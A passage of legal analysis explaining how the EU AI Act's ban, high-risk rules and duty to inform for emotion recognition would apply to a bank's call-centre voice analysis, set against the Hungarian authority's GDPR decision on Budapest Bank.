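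The negotiators did not follow this advice. In December 2023 they kept Parliament's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education but dropped it for the police and border authorities. Even Parliament's stricter version would have let a bank analyse its customers' emotions. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### The ban, the high-risk rules and the duty to inform

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The reasons given in Recital 44 are the technology's weak scientific basis and the imbalance of power at work and in education. The scientific doubts apply equally to customers, so the imbalance of power must be why the ban covers only these two settings.

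Annex III, point 1(c), classifies other emotion recognition systems as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, test accuracy, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. A deployer such as a bank must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, keep its logs and assign competent staff to oversee it.

Under Article 50(3), a deployer must also tell people that an emotion recognition system is in operation, no later than when they are first exposed to it.

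The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone the duty to inform people about emotion recognition. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

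| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine (the higher amount for a large company) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban, Article 5(1)(f) | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act duty to inform, Article 50(3) | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act high-risk duties, Annex III, point 1(c) | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| GDPR rules on principles, legal grounds and people's rights | 25 May 2018 | €20 million or 4% |

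The AI Act therefore raises the maximum fine only for analyzing employees, since the GDPR's maximum is still higher for analyzing customers. Neither maximum would have limited NAIH's fine, which was roughly 3% of the GDPR's €20 million.

The high-risk duties also have a large gap for older systems. Under Article 111(2), as amended, they do not apply to a system that was on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly after that date. According to a recital, the relevant date is that of the first unit of a given type and model. A bank could therefore install an older model in 2028 and still be exempt. Budapest Bank's software, which dates from 2017 or earlier, would be exempt as long as its design did not change significantly.

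The ban has no such exemption for older systems. It is less clear whether the duty to inform in Article 50(3) applies to them. Article 111(2) exempts older high-risk systems from "this Regulation", which would literally include that duty, but the recital refers to the provisions that apply to high-risk systems. The second reading, under which the duty would still apply, seems more sensible because telling callers about a system does not require redesigning it.

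### Is the software an emotion recognition system?

The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The developer's reference to predefined rules hardly mattered under the GDPR, but it could decide whether the AI Act applies. A model trained on labelled recordings would clearly qualify as an AI system, while a fixed list of keywords probably would not. The rest of this example assumes that the software used a trained model to estimate emotions.

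To count as emotion recognition under the Act, software must also infer emotions or intentions. Lewis Silkin reports that the bank's software measured the speed, volume and tone of speech, along with silences and people talking over each other, to gauge customers' satisfaction. Recital 18 lists satisfaction and anger as emotions. Detecting a raised voice counts as emotion recognition only if the software uses it to infer an emotion such as anger. A vendor cannot avoid the rules by calling the result an "angry attitude", according to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban took effect.

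The remaining condition, that the inference be based on biometric data, is more disputed. The GDPR and the 2021 proposal require that biometric data allow or confirm a person's unique identification, but the final AI Act drops this requirement. The European Commission concludes in a footnote that each definition applies within its own law. On that reading, pitch and loudness can be biometric data under the AI Act even if they don't identify anyone.

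The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* objects that the Commission appears to have disregarded Recital 14, which calls for interpreting the AI Act's concept of biometric data "in the light of" the GDPR's. If the GDPR's definition applied, the ban would not cover systems that read emotions without being able to identify anyone, which could include many voice analysis products.

The Commission has the better argument. The legislature removed the identification requirement from the article, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. The narrower definition would also defeat much of the purpose of the ban, since an employee is no less exposed when the software reading their mood cannot identify them. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*,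 2025), and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

Under the Commission's interpretation, the same voice data would be biometric under the AI Act and ordinary personal data under the GDPR. NAIH's decision not to apply Article 9 of the GDPR therefore would not exempt the software from the AI Act.

### Customers' voices

According to the European Commission, a call centre does not breach the ban in Article 5(1)(f) by tracking customers' anger or impatience through their voices, for instance to help employees cope with angry callers. Global Workplace Law & Policy also states that the ban does not cover customers, even when the people serving them are at work.

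The analysis would instead be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation on 19 May 2026, contain an example very close to Budapest Bank's system. In it, a call centre uses the tone, pitch and volume of customers' voices to gauge their satisfaction, and may use the results to improve customer care. The Commission adds that it does not matter whether the system is meant to identify the customer.

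Budapest Bank could not have avoided high-risk status under the AI Act on the ground that employees chose whom to phone back. Their involvement helped keep the case outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people. NAIH found that the bank's software did profile people, so the exemption would not apply even if a ranking that staff review counted as preparatory.

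High-risk status does not make the analysis lawful under the GDPR. This was also the position in the 2021 proposal, and the final Act keeps it in Article 2(7) and Recital 63. Future of Privacy Forum's post *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also notes that a practice outside the bans may still be unlawful under the GDPR.

A bank could satisfy Article 50(3) of the AI Act with a recorded message saying that software will estimate the caller's emotions, but that would not be enough under the GDPR. The AI Act gives the caller no general right to object and requires no balancing test. Buying a system that fully complied with the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI would therefore have remedied few of the failings for which NAIH fined Budapest Bank.

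NAIH's reasoning still applies to this part of the system, including its view that the benefits of emotion analysis rarely outweigh the harm. The high-risk rules may make that view easier to test, because providers will have to state how accurate their systems are. High accuracy would strengthen a bank's case in the balancing test, but it would not show that the bank needs to know how its customers feel.

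Other bans in the AI Act could still cover some uses of customers' emotions. The European Commission mentions the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. A bank might breach them if it detected distress in order to push customers into ruinous loans, but it almost certainly would not if it phoned annoyed customers to resolve a complaint.

### Employees' voices

The ban would cover the bank's analysis of its call handlers. The European Commission says a call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track employees' emotions, such as anger. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecoms and energy regulator, repeats the example in *Prohibited practices*. The ban's exceptions for medical and safety purposes would not apply, because Budapest Bank used the results to rate its staff. The Commission limits safety to the protection of life and health, and excludes general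 stress monitoring from the exceptions.

The Commission would still allow employers to use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results do not reach HR staff and cannot affect the employee's assessment or promotion. The bank's ratings would not meet these conditions. Even employers who meet them would take a risk, because Article 5(1)(f) contains no exception for training and a court might not accept one. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), which uses sentiment analysis of sales calls as a case study, also predicts that the nuances of the Commission's interpretation will cause difficulties in practice.

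The ban is harder to apply to a bank that wants to analyse only its customers, because a recorded call also contains the employee's voice. The European Commission accepts that a system aimed at people other than staff, such as one that detects aggression in a stadium crowd, may unavoidably pick up employees' emotions. It considers such a system outside the ban if assessing employees is not its main objective, but the deployer must use safeguards to avoid screening them and ensure that the system does not harm them. The Future of Privacy Forum finds the guidance on mixed systems superficial and considers it unclear whether the ban covers a system that detects emotions only as a secondary function.

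A call centre has less excuse than a stadium for analysing its employees' emotions, because it can record the two sides of a call on separate tracks and analyse only the customer's. If it scores both voices and only promises not to look at the employees' results, it takes a much greater legal risk.

Article 5(1)(f) mentions only inferring emotions, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch data protection authority applies the ban to identifying or inferring either emotions or intentions. Under this reading, an employer that used facial expressions in meetings to predict who was about to resign would breach the ban. The authority also applies the ban to recruitment and work from home.

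The Forum considers the position on intentions unclear, but the European Commission also states that the ban covers identifying or inferring "emotions or intentions". The Commission and the Dutch authority are therefore closer than the Forum suggests. Neither extends the ban to customers. When the Dutch authority sought views on the ban in 2024, EPIC asked for it to cover customers, arguing that emotion recognition is risky and ineffective in every setting.

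### Keywords

The bank's software also searched the recordings for keywords. The European Commission says that inferring emotions from written text, for example by analysing the tone of an article, does not involve biometric data and so falls outside the ban. Software must process a voice to recognise spoken keywords, but if it then infers emotions only from the words, as it could from a transcript, the same reasoning should apply.

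A keyword search that flagged customers who said "complaint" or "cancel" would therefore probably not count as emotion recognition under the AI Act. The GDPR would still apply to it in full. A keyword system applied to employees could still be high-risk, because Annex III also covers AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

Budapest Bank combined keywords and voice analysis in one ranking. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats AI systems that jointly influence a decision about an individual as a single system, so that companies cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting a product into modules. The bank therefore could not have avoided that status by describing the keyword search as a separate tool. It would have had to remove the voice analysis, which is close to what NAIH ordered.

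### Did the decision influence the ban?

The Future of Privacy Forum finds the reasoning behind the ban "reminiscent" of NAIH's reasoning about employees, because both rest on employees' weaker position. This resemblance is weak evidence that lawmakers relied on the decision. The Forum does not claim that they did, and it cites no amendment, committee report or other legislative document that mentions the case.

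NAIH and the legislature could easily have reached the idea independently. Before 2022, European data protection authorities had long warned that employees can rarely give their employer free consent. Both could also draw on Joint Opinion 5/2021. The Forum reports that NAIH referred specifically to the opinion in the Budapest Bank decision, which confirms that it informed NAIH's view of the technology. But the opinion cannot explain the focus on the workplace, because it called for a ban on inferring emotions almost everywhere.

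The AI Act also differs from the most distinctive part of the decision. NAIH told the bank to stop analysing emotions on customer service calls, but the Act leaves that practice legal. If lawmakers had modelled the Act on the case, they would probably have restricted the use of emotion recognition on customers more strictly, or at least explained why they had not.

### Enforcement

National authorities have been able to fine companies for breaching the ban since 2 August 2025, six months after it took effect. Each EU country designates its own authorities to supervise compliance with the AI Act, and NAIH does not automatically have that role for commercial systems. Under Article 74(6), the financial supervisor normally oversees high-risk systems that banks use in direct connection with their financial services. In Hungary, that supervisor is the central bank, Magyar Nemzeti Bank. It is debatable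 whether choosing which annoyed customers to phone back is directly connected with a financial service.

NAIH would still enforce the GDPR against the same software. Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, public bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights can go through the responsible supervisory authority to obtain documentation kept under the Act. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so NAIH should be able to see a provider's accuracy tests this way.

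It is unclear how strictly authorities will apply the ban to call centres. The Bundesnetzagentur's call-centre example is a hypothetical in its guidance for companies. In its post, the Future of Privacy Forum mentions no fine under the ban. The enforcement case it discusses is Budapest Bank, which NAIH decided under the GDPR three years before the ban applied.
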